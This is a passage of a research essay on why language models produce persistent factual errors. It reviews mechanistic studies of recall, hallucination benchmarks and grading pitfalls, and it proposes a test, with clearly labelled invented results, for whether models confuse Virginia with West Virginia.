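The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" is better evidence of an error in the weights. It is meaningless, but by April 2025 it had appeared in 22 scientific papers. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces it to 1950s papers printed in columns. The software that digitised them joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* reports that Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer, had already suggested this kind of origin.

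The phrase then appeared in two papers by Iranian scientists in 2017 and 2019, probably through a separate mistake. In Farsi, the words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a real technique.

Snoswell and colleagues tested which models had learned the phrase by giving them extracts from the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, while the earlier GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers compared what is known about the models' training text and identified Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, as the most likely source.

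GPT-3 is also much larger than the two earlier models, so it may have been better at memorising a rare phrase. Because the extracts came from the misread papers, a model that completed them with the nonsense phrase was reproducing its source accurately. Asking the models directly whether the technique exists would better test whether they had learned a false fact.

In *It's Not a Lie If You Believe It*, the blogger shubhamg describes a similar problem with a scene from the sitcom *Seinfeld*. Jerry takes a lie-detector test, and his friend George, the show's habitual liar, only gives him advice. The blogger typed a question that was full of errors but correctly took the scene to be about Jerry. With search turned off, Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly replied that it was George in 19 of 30 attempts, and its successor, Opus 5, did so in 2 of 30. This is one person's test and relies mainly on a single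 question.

When the blogger asked plainly who took the test, Opus 4.8 was wrong only once in 180 attempts, so its error was a slip, even though it had given the same wrong name confidently and often. The blogger suspects that people's retellings of the episode favour George, but did not check any training text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the plain question wrong all 36 times, but named George 20 times and another character, Elaine, 16 times.

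## What happens inside the model

Training text can suggest where a wrong answer came from. To learn how the model produces it, researchers can interrupt an open model's computation partway through and see whether the answer changes. Their results suggest that some wrong answers, especially about well-known people, come from much the same process as correct ones, which makes these errors hard to detect.

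### How a model recalls a fact

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Each layer updates each token's hidden state using attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes one token at a time. Both add their output to the hidden state, so information builds up from layer to layer.

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traces how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". The study used about 1,200 sentences per model, all of which the model completed correctly.

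The early layers gather information about the subject at the last token of its name. When the researchers read the hidden state for "Iron Man" as if it came from the final layer, the top tokens included "Marvel", "Stark" and "suit". In the later layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens for a typical subject appeared in Wikipedia passages about it. Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs reduced this share by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%.

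The middle layers then carry information to the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. The relation ("is owned by") arrives before the subject. When the researchers stopped the last token from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%.

Finally, attention in the upper layers extracts the attribute. In 68% of the sentences, the model's final answer ranked first in the output of at least one attention layer. That answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's hidden state, so attention had selected it from many other candidates.

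The components that contribute most to factual recall differ between models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, examined 17 models and found that early attention layers contributed more than early MLPs in those based on Qwen.

After a model processes "Obama" in the prompt "Barack Obama was born in the city of", its hidden state may contain links to both Honolulu, where he was born, and Chicago, where he built his career. The upper layers have to use "born" to choose between them. If the link to Chicago is strong enough, the model may answer "Chicago" even though every step has worked much as it does for a correct answer.

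### Wrong answers that rely on the subject

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, use the Obama example to introduce what they call associated hallucinations. They contrast it with a model that places the birth of Brenda Johnston, about whom it has learned nothing, in Portland. (Their example of a correct answer, that Obama "studied in the city of Chicago", is itself wrong. His universities were in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts, and he taught law in Chicago.)

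Both birthplaces are only illustrations. The experiments used 12,293 questions about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates. For each wrong answer, Cheang and colleagues blocked attention from the subject's name and measured how much the probabilities for the next token changed. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence

JS = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m)

where p and q are a token's probabilities before and after the block, m is their average, and the sums run over all tokens. With natural logarithms, JS is zero if nothing changes and 0.69 if the two distributions don't overlap at all. Suppose the model chooses between "Chicago" and one other answer. If blocking "Barack Obama" cuts the probability of "Chicago" from 90% to 10%, JS is 0.37. If it falls only from 60% to 40%, JS is 0.02.

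The threshold was the average JS for correct answers. Errors above it counted as association-driven, and the rest as unassociated.

| Type of answer | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Association-driven error | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Other error | 7,381 | 7,655 |

Association-driven errors made up 16% of LLaMA's errors overall, but the share was much higher for well-known subjects than for obscure ones. Cheang and colleagues divided the subjects into three groups by Wikipedia page views. Between the least and most popular groups, association-driven errors rose from about 1% to 29% of wrong answers. As a share of all answers, they rose from 1% to 14%, while correct answers rose from 5% to 52%.

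These errors followed the same path as correct recall. Corrupting the subject's hidden states, blocking attention from the subject, or corrupting the last token's hidden state affected both these errors and correct answers in similar layers. The other errors depended much less on the subject.

The last token's hidden states also differed between the two kinds of error. At layer 25 of 32, the average cosine similarity between hidden states was about 0.2 among association-driven errors, about the same among correct answers, and about 0.5 among the other errors (identical directions would score 1). When little information about the person reaches the last token, its hidden state mostly reflects the wording of the question, which was the same for every person. The other errors therefore formed a separate cluster, while the association-driven errors were scattered among the correct answers.

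There is some evidence that other models also produce errors through separate mechanisms. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) compares two Gemma 2 models' errors on two sets of questions. Errors on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, coincided with strong retrieval of associations that the models failed to suppress. Errors on NQ-Open, a set of general factual questions, reflected a failure to combine relevant facts into an answer.

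### Detectors and refusal training

Cheang and colleagues tested five detectors on each kind of error separately. The table gives the AUROC for LLaMA-3-8B, where 0.5 is chance.

| Detector | Association-driven errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's hidden states | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 |
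| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The detectors seem to register whether the model has drawn on information about the subject, rather than whether its answer is true. That would let them flag "Portland" for Brenda Johnston, but not "Chicago" for Obama. The best probe still scored well above chance on association-driven errors, so the hidden states contain some information that distinguishes these errors from correct answers.

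Refusal training had the same problem. The researchers trained LLaMA to decline 1,000 questions it had got wrong while keeping its answers to 1,000 it had got right. When the wrong answers were association-driven, the model refused only 33% of new questions of that kind. When the wrong answers were errors of the other kind, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind, but it also refused 29.5% of the questions it had answered correctly and 28% of those with association-driven errors. This second version was therefore no more likely to refuse when it had a false association than when it was right.

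Models may have an internal signal for familiar subjects that affects whether they answer or refuse. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such signals in Gemma 2 models with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks hidden states into simpler components. Some components were active almost only for entities the model could recall facts about, and others almost only for unfamiliar ones. Strengthening an "unknown" component made the 2-billion-parameter chat model refuse nearly every question about unfamiliar entities, and even a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening a "known" component made it invent details about a player who doesn't exist.

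These components respond to the entity, not to a particular fact about it. "Barack Obama" would presumably activate the "known" component for questions about either his presidency or his birthplace, so the signal would not trigger a refusal even if the model was about to give his birthplace incorrectly as "Chicago".

### Problems with the sorting rule

The line between association-driven and other errors depends on the threshold, which is the average for correct answers. Cheang and colleagues applied it only to wrong answers. Many correct answers must also fall below it, so an error can rely on the subject as much as those answers do and still count as unassociated. With a lower threshold, the association-driven group would be larger and might be easier to detect.

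The way Cheang and colleagues labeled the errors also partly determines their results. They acknowledge this for the attention test, since they used attention to sort the errors, but they treat the tests on the subject's and the last token's hidden states as independent evidence. However, information about the subject reaches the last token through attention, so if blocking that attention changes an answer, corrupting the subject's hidden states probably will too.

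Some of the gap in detection also results from the sorting. The rule puts the errors that look most like recall in one group and those that look least like it in the other, so a detector that responds to recall will do worse on the first group. But the probes could still have found a separate signal of truth, and they found only a weak one.

A more basic objection is that an answer can depend on the subject even if the model has stored no false link. For example, the models that Wang and colleagues trained guessed the birthplaces of invented people from their surnames. Blocking the name would probably change such a guess considerably, so the rule could count the guess as association-driven.

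The main experiments used one greedy answer per question and one wording per relation, so they don't show that the errors were persistent. In a separate test with five samples per question at temperature 0.7, the association-driven errors were somewhat less consistent than the correct answers (AUROC 0.62), so some of these errors may be guesses or slips.

Both models are small and answered under 30% of the questions correctly. A larger model would know many more of these facts, and its mix of errors could be quite different. The results are good evidence that a wrong answer can resemble recall internally, but 16% is not an estimate of how common learned false associations are.

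### Keeping similar names apart

Recall can also go wrong at the start, if the model confuses the subject with something else. If "Virginia" is a single token, "Virginia" and "West Virginia" end in the same token. The early layers gather facts about the subject at its last token, so the model has to bring in "West" from the token before. Ferrando and colleagues found that early attention layers in Gemma 2 merge an entity's name into its last token. If too little information about "West" reaches the last token, later layers could retrieve facts about the wrong state.

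Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (*On Entity Identification in Language Models*, 2025) tested how well five models with up to 13 billion parameters distinguish entities. They collected hidden states for mentions of about 7,900 entities in 164,500 sentences and averaged them for each entity. They then matched each mention to the nearest average and checked whether it was the correct entity's.

Their F1 score combines inverse purity and purity. Suppose ten sentences mention West Virginia, and nine of those mentions are closest to West Virginia's average. The inverse purity is 9/10, or 0.9. If three mentions of Virginia are also closest to that average, the group has twelve members and its purity is 9/12, or 0.75. The F1 score is then 2 × 0.9 × 0.75/(0.9 + 0.75), or about 0.82.

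The models scored 0.8 to 0.9 on names that can refer to more than one entity, measured by a summary of F1 across levels of ambiguity. Much of that score came from context. Llama-2-7B scored 0.38 before its first layer and 0.87 at layer 8. Mentions of Georgia the country and Georgia the US state were mixed together at first and clearly separate by layer 8.

A model can confuse two entities even when their hidden states are separate. Sakata and colleagues inserted the hidden state of a mention into a question asking which of two entities, such as San Diego or San Francisco, it referred to. Llama-2-13B chose correctly about 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It was only slightly more accurate for entities with better-separated hidden states (correlation 0.18).

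The test may also make separation look easier than it is in normal use. The researchers gave the models each sentence twice, so at the second mention the models had already processed the words that follow the name. The researchers also reduced the hidden states to 20 dimensions with a method that uses the entity labels to find the directions that best separate the entities. They point out that the test can't reveal a confusion between two entities if one is missing from the data.

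A model can also lose the right meaning in later layers. *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a 0.6-billion-parameter model processes the word "bank" in a context about a river. Its hidden states are at first closest to words about rivers, but they drift towards finance, and so does its answer.

### Interference between similar entities

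Models represent far more features than they have neurons, so features have to share them, as *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) explains. Learning about one entity could therefore disturb what a model has stored about another. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues tested whether this happens more between similar entities.

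Researchers taught a small Qwen model which countries invented places belong to. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The researchers then tested the model on real facts it had known before this training. After a million new facts about places with realistic names, accuracy on the real facts had fallen by 39 percentage points from its peak. With random codes, it fell by no more than 4 points at any scale.

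To vary the similarity more gradually, they replaced one or two pieces of each realistic name with pieces of random code and taught the model 10,000 facts of each kind.

| Names of the new places | Similarity to real cities before training | Fall in accuracy on known facts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random code | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
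| Realistic name | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The number of new facts was the same each time, so a simple shortage of memory doesn't explain the pattern. Kaplan and colleagues explain it by treating the model as a memory that links each subject's hidden state to an answer. When the model learns a new fact, the score of an answer y for an existing subject changes by

change in score = η × A × ρ

where η is the learning rate, A is how strongly the new fact favours y, and ρ is the overlap between the two subjects' hidden states. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes Milan slightly towards Greece. A known fact is lost when these pushes lift a wrong answer above the right one.

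By their approximation, the risk depends on how far the right answer is ahead of the alternatives and on S, the sum of the squared overlaps ρ² over all the new facts. Ten thousand facts with an overlap of 0.1 give S = 100, and so do a million facts with an overlap of 0.01. A few very similar entities can raise the risk as much as many dissimilar ones.

These experiments added new facts after the original training, whereas pretraining mixes facts about different entities throughout. Kaplan and colleagues also measured how many questions the model stopped answering correctly, not whether it began to give one particular wrong answer consistently.

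Much larger models still mix up similar entities. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* reports error rates on 2,925 questions about pairs of scientists with similar careers. Each question gives a description that fits both scientists, adds a fact that rules one out, and asks which scientist is described. Error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had helped write the questions, to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. GPT-5.2 was wrong 10 to 12% of the time.

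In more than half of the cases GPT-5.2 got wrong, it had correctly answered separate questions about the deciding fact for both scientists. It made no errors when the prompt included both profiles. Most of its errors were therefore slips rather than learned false associations. Fame didn't explain the errors either, because every model did better when the wrong scientist was the more famous one.

### Predictions for Virginia and West Virginia

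Kaplan and colleagues' formula suggests two ways that the states could interfere with each other. Both are extrapolations from small models, not reported results.

When a model is asked for the capital of West Virginia, its hidden state for the subject, "West Virginia", probably overlaps with its hidden state for "Virginia", because the two states share a word in their names, a border and much of their history. Training on text about Virginia's capital would then push the answer from Charleston towards Richmond. If the training text contains more about Virginia than about West Virginia, the model should give Virginia's answers for West Virginia more often than the reverse.

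In a question about Harpers Ferry, the town is the subject and the states are possible answers. The similarity between the states' names should matter less here, since one answer begins with "West" and the other with "Virginia". The overlap between the town's hidden state and those of other towns should matter more. Every passage that places nearby Leesburg or Winchester in Virginia could also push the model's answer for Harpers Ferry slightly towards Virginia. These pushes all favour the same answer, so they might produce a consistent error, although according to Kaplan and colleagues' analysis, a steady push fades once the model has learned the facts behind it.

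To test the first prediction, researchers could ask the model the same questions about both states and count how often it gives the other state's answer. For each error, they could also check whether the hidden state at "Virginia" already resembled the model's representation of the wrong state. If it did, the model confused the two names early on, but if it resembled the representation of the right state, the mistake came later, when the model read out the answer.

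## Measuring learned errors in question-answering benchmarks

Outsiders usually can't inspect a commercial model's hidden states, but they can grade its answers to a benchmark's fixed set of questions. The main score is usually accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, or some kind of hallucination rate. Neither separates guesses from learned false associations, because both count every wrong answer the same way.

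Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. We then ask each model all 100 questions ten times, with these invented results.

| | Right every time | Sometimes right | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 questions | 50 questions | 10 questions |
| Model B | 59 questions | 2 questions | 39 questions |

Two models can both average 60% over repeated runs of a benchmark, even if most of model A's errors appear in only some runs and model B's hardly change. Errors on questions a model never answers correctly can come from either learned false associations or guesses, so a tester has to record the wrong answers as well as the grades. Rewording the questions would also reveal slips, and letting the model decline to answer would remove some of the guesses.

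Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, released in November 2026, repeatedly asks models the same easy questions in arithmetic, reading and logic. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right every time on just over 92% of them. The top twelve models each answered between 99.3% and 100% of the questions correctly at least once. They therefore failed at most 0.7% of the questions on every attempt, so nearly all their unreliability on easy questions came from errors that appeared on some attempts but not others. Questions about obscure people and places could give a very different result.

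### Falsehoods copied from people

*TruthfulQA* (2021) tests for errors that models learn from human writing. Its 817 questions cover 38 categories and are designed to elicit popular misconceptions. The best model tested, a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. On the other 42%, it gave a substantive but false answer, often a common misconception.

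Larger models were less truthful. If the errors had been guesses about unfamiliar facts, larger models should have made fewer of them, because they learn more facts in training. A model that predicts human text more accurately can also reproduce more of the mistakes that people make in it.

Each question comes with a list of accepted right answers and a list of known wrong ones. *CHORD* (2026) explains that a common, fluent answer may be the false one the question is meant to expose. An answer that matches a known wrong one is better evidence of a learned error than a wrong answer alone, though a model could also arrive at a misconception by guessing. The list of wrong answers can't cover mistakes that people don't make, such as a model placing everyone called Howell in Camden.

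Researchers still use TruthfulQA and two older sets of general questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, but current models do too well on all three for the scores to distinguish the models.

### Correct, incorrect and not attempted

OpenAI released SimpleQA in late 2024 as a harder test. It has 4,326 short questions, mostly about obscure facts, and a language model grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reduced it to 1,000 questions by removing near-duplicates, and corrected some answers. The original had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, so a single weakness could count many times.

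They tested 13 models without web search. The table shows five of them, with the incorrect share calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Correct when attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 43.6% | 1.1% | 55.9% |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 43.7% | 5.4% | 53.8% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 62.6% | 3.0% | 35.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% | 54.1% |
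| GPT-5 Nano | 10.2% | 32.0% | 57.8% | 24.2% |

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 were about equally accurate when they attempted an answer, but GPT-5 gave nearly three times as many wrong answers because it attempted far more questions. The official score is 2ab/(a + b), where a is overall accuracy and b is accuracy on attempted questions. GPT-4o scores higher than Claude Opus 4 on this measure (34.9 versus 28.3), although it gave almost four times as many wrong answers.

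Grading each response as correct, incorrect or declined isn't enough to identify which errors were learned. For example, Claude Opus 4 declined almost two-thirds of the questions and was wrong on 46% of those it answered, but the grades don't separate learned errors from other errors.

Some testers now discourage models from declining to answer. The research group Epoch AI reports on its *SimpleQA Verified* page that, in its own runs of the test, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%, which made their accuracy hard to compare. Since August 2026, Epoch AI has told models "This is a guessing game, not a test" and asked for their best guess. Among the models it retested, the average share of questions declined fell from 15% to under 1%.

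Requiring a model to answer every question makes accuracy comparisons fairer but learned errors harder to find, because many questions the model would have declined become guesses. It would help to run the benchmark both with and without the option to decline. If the model gives the same wrong answer both times, a forced guess is a less likely explanation.

Scores have risen quickly on AA-Omniscience, a newer test that subtracts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer, on a scale from −100 to 100. When it appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and Gemini 3 Pro led with 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the test, reports that GPT-6 Astra reached 44 in 2026. On a later version of the test, the company lists Claude Fable 5.2 as the most accurate model, with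 79% of answers correct.

The test also has a hallucination rate, which arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) describes as how often a model gave a wrong answer, instead of saying it didn't know, among the questions it couldn't answer correctly. The lowest rate on the later version is 4%, for two Gemini 4 models. But LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, comes next with 8%, and a model with about a billion parameters led an earlier ranking with 1%. A model that knows little can still achieve a low rate by declining to answer nearly every question it doesn't know the answer to.

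A low hallucination rate leaves fewer errors to investigate. If a model answers 70% of questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 4%, it gives wrong answers to 4% of the remaining 30%, or only 1.2% of all questions. These errors are a good place to look for learned false associations because the model could have declined to answer without penalty.

### The rephrasing test

Kim and colleagues turn their distinction between confabulations and semantic illusions into a labelling test. They ask a question in its original wording, then try paraphrases, different instructions and different sampling settings, without adding hints. They give each question one label for a given model.

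| Label | Original wording | All conditions together |
|---|---|---|
| Not a hallucination | Right | Any result |
| Semantic illusion | Not right | At least one right answer |
| Expressed uncertainty | Not right | No right answer, and at least one expression of uncertainty |
| Confabulation | Wrong | Always wrong, with no expression of uncertainty |

The test was run on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B with questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Each question had 30 paraphrases, which were combined with three instructions that asked only for an answer and five sampling settings, for a total of 450 combinations per question.

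About ten paraphrases are enough for a tester, since their labels agreed well with those from all 30. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was about 0.8. If two sets of labels would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.8 means they agree 90% of the time. The labels were also fairly stable across sampling settings. Llama's exact wording matched only 34% of the time, but its labels agreed 85% of the time.

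As Kim and colleagues added paraphrases, the share of errors that moved from confabulation to semantic illusion levelled off at 18 to 24%. Errors can't move back, because a later wrong answer doesn't cancel an earlier right one. The confabulation rate is therefore an upper limit on the share of facts that the model can't produce under any wording.

An error counts as a semantic illusion if the model answers even one paraphrase of the question correctly, so some errors will fall into this category because of a lucky guess. If a model has a 2% chance of guessing correctly each time, and its guesses are independent, it has an 18% chance of at least one right answer in ten paraphrases and a 45% chance in thirty. For the typical semantic illusion, Gemma answered only 17% of the paraphrases correctly and Llama 13%, which is low enough for the category to include guesses as well as slips.

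The confabulation label doesn't show that a model has learned a false association, because a model can also get every rephrasing of a question wrong when it lacks the knowledge to answer. Comparing the wrong answers with each other would help distinguish these cases.

With the three answer-only instructions, 36% of errors were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. When Kim and colleagues added a fourth instruction that allowed "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. Most of the persistent errors therefore concerned facts about which the model would express uncertainty if allowed to. Firm false associations should be more common in the remaining 4%, but a single "I don't know" removes an error from that group, even if the model otherwise always gives the same wrong answer.

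Kim and colleagues then tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, giving each only the original question. Seven of the methods rely on signs of uncertainty, and the table gives averages for these seven.

| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors missed, answer-only labels | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| Errors missed, labels with "I don't know" allowed | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |
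| Detected errors corrected, answer-only labels | 3.9% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| Detected errors corrected, labels with "I don't know" allowed | 2.2% | 30.4% | 0.4% |

The methods were best at detecting confabulations on questions where the model would say "I don't know" if given the option. On average, they missed half of the confabulations that remained when the model had that option. This miss rate varied widely between methods, with a standard deviation of about 33 percentage points, so the average is only a rough guide. Miss rates also don't measure how many correct answers a method wrongly flags.

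The difference in correction is much clearer. Semantic illusions are easier to correct partly by definition, since the model has already answered correctly on another attempt. But methods that supply outside knowledge corrected only about 20% of confabulations, even though they should be able to correct those too. Kim and colleagues suggest that these methods often don't supply the missing fact. Among uncertainty-based methods, those that use the model's internal states detected confabulations best.

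Few published studies report errors in a way that allows such comparisons. Kim and colleagues examined 91 papers on text models with "hallucination" in the title, from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined a hallucination as a confident error, while 40% counted any factual error. Fifteen percent concluded that models needed outside knowledge, but most of those had not checked whether rephrasing would correct the errors. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought hallucination should be distinguished from uncertainty, but only four said their own work did so.

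### Tests of association and ambiguity

General benchmarks include some questions that happen to contain a misleading association a model might follow. The TrapQA benchmark, which includes the questions about similar scientists in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, consists entirely of such questions. One describes a physicist who won the Nobel Prize, the Max Planck Medal and the Franklin Medal but "did not formulate the theory of special relativity", and offers Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein as answers. The correct answer is Fermi, but relativity is strongly associated with Einstein.

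With little reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly answered both probes, the separate questions about the deciding fact, in 76% of cases. It still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those cases, compared with 40% of the rest. About 61% of its errors therefore involved facts that it got right when asked directly. More reasoning lowered its overall error rate from 23.9% to 6.2%, but helped GPT-5.2 much less.

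Any errors that come from a learned false association are probably among those where the model also failed a probe, for instance by answering that Fermi formulated special relativity. But a model may also fail a probe because it lacks the relevant knowledge. No model failed both probes in more than 5.5% of its errors.

All four scientist questions on the *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* project page are about something a scientist did not do or win. A model could fail them by ignoring the word "not" rather than by confusing two people. But six of the eight model settings made no errors when the prompt included both scientists' profiles, so they could handle the negation when given the facts.

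TrapQA also has 500 everyday questions that don't depend on stored facts about people. A typical one asks whether to walk or drive to a nearby vehicle inspection. The short distance suggests walking, but the inspector needs to see the vehicle. Error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. Associations can therefore mislead a model even when the prompt contains all the information needed to answer.

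Researchers can also test for a preferred association by using names with two meanings. In *To Know or Not To Know?*, Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024) chose 49 names that can refer to a company or to something else, such as Apple, Jaguar and Boeing. They first confirmed that each of six models, all now old, could describe both meanings. To find which meaning a model preferred, they asked it to group a list of names by what the names had in common. They then asked for a property that fits only one meaning, such as a company's founding year or a person's date of birth.

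| Meaning the question requires | Right meaning, name only | Right meaning, type stated |
|---|---|---|
| The model's preferred one | 85.4% | 99.0% |
| The other one | 74.5% | 85.1% |

A question can state the type of thing it is about, for example by asking about "company Apple" instead of "Apple". Even then, the models chose the wrong meaning about 15% of the time when the intended meaning wasn't the one they preferred. When asked for the date of birth of "a person Boeing", Mixtral replied that Boeing is a corporation. The preferred meaning was usually the one with more Wikipedia page views.

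Sedova and colleagues graded only whether the model chose the right meaning, so a wrong birth date for the right person counted as a success. With only 49 names, each one changes the score by about two percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. The design is still useful for Virginia and West Virginia because it tests separately whether a model mistakes each one for the other. Averaging the two results would hide confusion that occurs in only one direction.

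### Wrong keys, changed facts and string matching

Wrong answer keys are particularly harmful in a search for learned false associations. A model that has learned the true answer will give it however the question is worded, and the benchmark will mark it wrong each time, so it looks like a learned false association. Suppose the answer keys for 30 of 1,000 questions are wrong, and a model consistently gives the true answer to 24 of those 30. If the model also has 40 real learned false associations, 24 of its 64 repeated "errors", or 38%, are mistakes in the benchmark.

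Haas and colleagues removed 145 of 1,218 questions, or 12%, because they were ambiguous or their sources disagreed. The share of such questions in SimpleQA may be lower, because at earlier stages they had favoured questions that three leading models all got wrong. This keeps a test difficult but also tends to keep questions with faulty answer keys.

The cleaned set still contains some errors. One of the paper's six sample questions from this set asks for the latitude of Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, but the answer key gives 33.7738, which is the city's longitude. The latitude is about 14 degrees south, so a model that answers correctly would be marked wrong every time.

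An answer key can also go out of date. TrapQA's questions often depend on a prize that a scientist has never won, and a living scientist might win it later. The benchmark would then count correct answers from a model with newer training text as a repeated error. A question about which state Harpers Ferry belongs to needs a date because the answer changed in 1863.

To find grading mistakes, Haas and colleagues had the original SimpleQA grader mark the same replies ten times at a high temperature, then read the replies whose grades varied most. The grader had trouble with approximate numbers, extra information and partial refusals. For a question about the number of UN Volunteers in 2019, it rejected 8,333 because the key was 8,282. The new key accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. The new instructions also count a reply as not attempted if it lists several candidates without choosing one,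 so a model can't gain by listing every possibility.

Simpler graders compare the text of a reply with the reference answer. *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* (2026) still grades TriviaQA and Natural Questions by exact match. Another common method accepts any reply that contains the reference answer. Both methods can make mistakes. If the reference answer is "Virginia", exact match can reject the correct reply "the state of Virginia", and the second method can accept the wrong reply "West Virginia".

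| Right answer | Reply | Exact match | Reply contains the answer | Proper grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia | It is in West Virginia. | Wrong | Right | Right |
| West Virginia | Virginia | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Virginia | West Virginia | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| West Virginia | Virginia, not West Virginia | Wrong | Right | Wrong |

The problem in the third row is the most serious for this pair. A grader that looks for the right answer inside the reply marks "Virginia" wrong when the answer is West Virginia, but marks "West Virginia" correct when the answer is Virginia. The confusion would look one-sided even if the model made both mistakes equally often.

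A language model used as a grader can avoid this but may be too lenient in other ways. The SimpleQA Verified instructions tell the grader to accept "Michelle" for "Michelle Obama" because the surname is obvious from the question. If a grader treated a missing "West" the same way, it would accept "Virginia" for "West Virginia".

### A protocol for Virginia and West Virginia

To test whether a model has learned to confuse the two states, we could start with 60 attributes that both have, such as the capital, the state tree and the governor in a given year. The answers have to differ, which rules out the state bird because both states chose the northern cardinal. Each attribute gives one question about each state, and someone should check every answer against a current source.

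We would ask each question in ten wordings and draw ten samples per wording at temperature 1, with web search off. That gives 100 answers per question and 6,000 per state. A grader would classify each answer as the right answer, the other state's answer, another wrong answer, or an abstention. If the grader matches text, it should check for "West Virginia" before "Virginia".

These invented results show how to read individual questions about West Virginia.

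| Fact | Right | Virginia's answer | Other wrong answers | Wordings where Virginia's answer was most common | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 10 | No error |
| State tree | 1 | 98 | 1 | 10 of 10 | Learned false association |
| State flower | 52 | 47 | 1 | 5 of 10 | Slip |
| Governor in 1925 | 6 | 9 | 85, mostly different names | 1 of 10 | Guess |

We can call an error a persistent swap if at least 90 of the 100 answers give the other state's answer and that answer is the most common for every wording of the question. Under the rephrasing test, the one right answer about the state tree could lead us to classify the error as a semantic illusion. Counting all 100 answers gives less weight to one lucky sample.

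Virginia's answers might also appear often because Virginia is the better-known state. To check, we could count how often the model gives the answers of unrelated states with similar populations, using New Jersey in place of Virginia and Idaho in place of West Virginia. We would have to exclude any fact for which a comparison state has the same answer as Virginia or West Virginia. The results below are again invented.

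| Questions about | Answers from the other state | Persistent swaps | Answers from the comparison state |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia | Virginia: 1,020 of 6,000 (17%) | 8 of 60 | New Jersey: 30 of 6,000 (0.5%) |
| Virginia | West Virginia: 210 of 6,000 (3.5%) | 1 of 60 | Idaho: 18 of 6,000 (0.3%) |

With these results, Virginia's size alone would not explain the errors, because New Jersey's answers rarely appear. The cause could still be the shared name, border or history. Adding Kentucky, which borders both states but has a different name, would help separate these explanations.

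Counting questions is safer than counting answers, because the 6,000 answers are not independent. About three-quarters of Virginia's 1,020 answers would come from the eight persistent swaps. If swaps in both directions were equally likely, nine swaps would split 8 to 1 or more unevenly about 4% of the time. Three swaps would all go the same way 25% of the time, so a test with only a few questions could easily suggest a directional pattern that doesn't exist.

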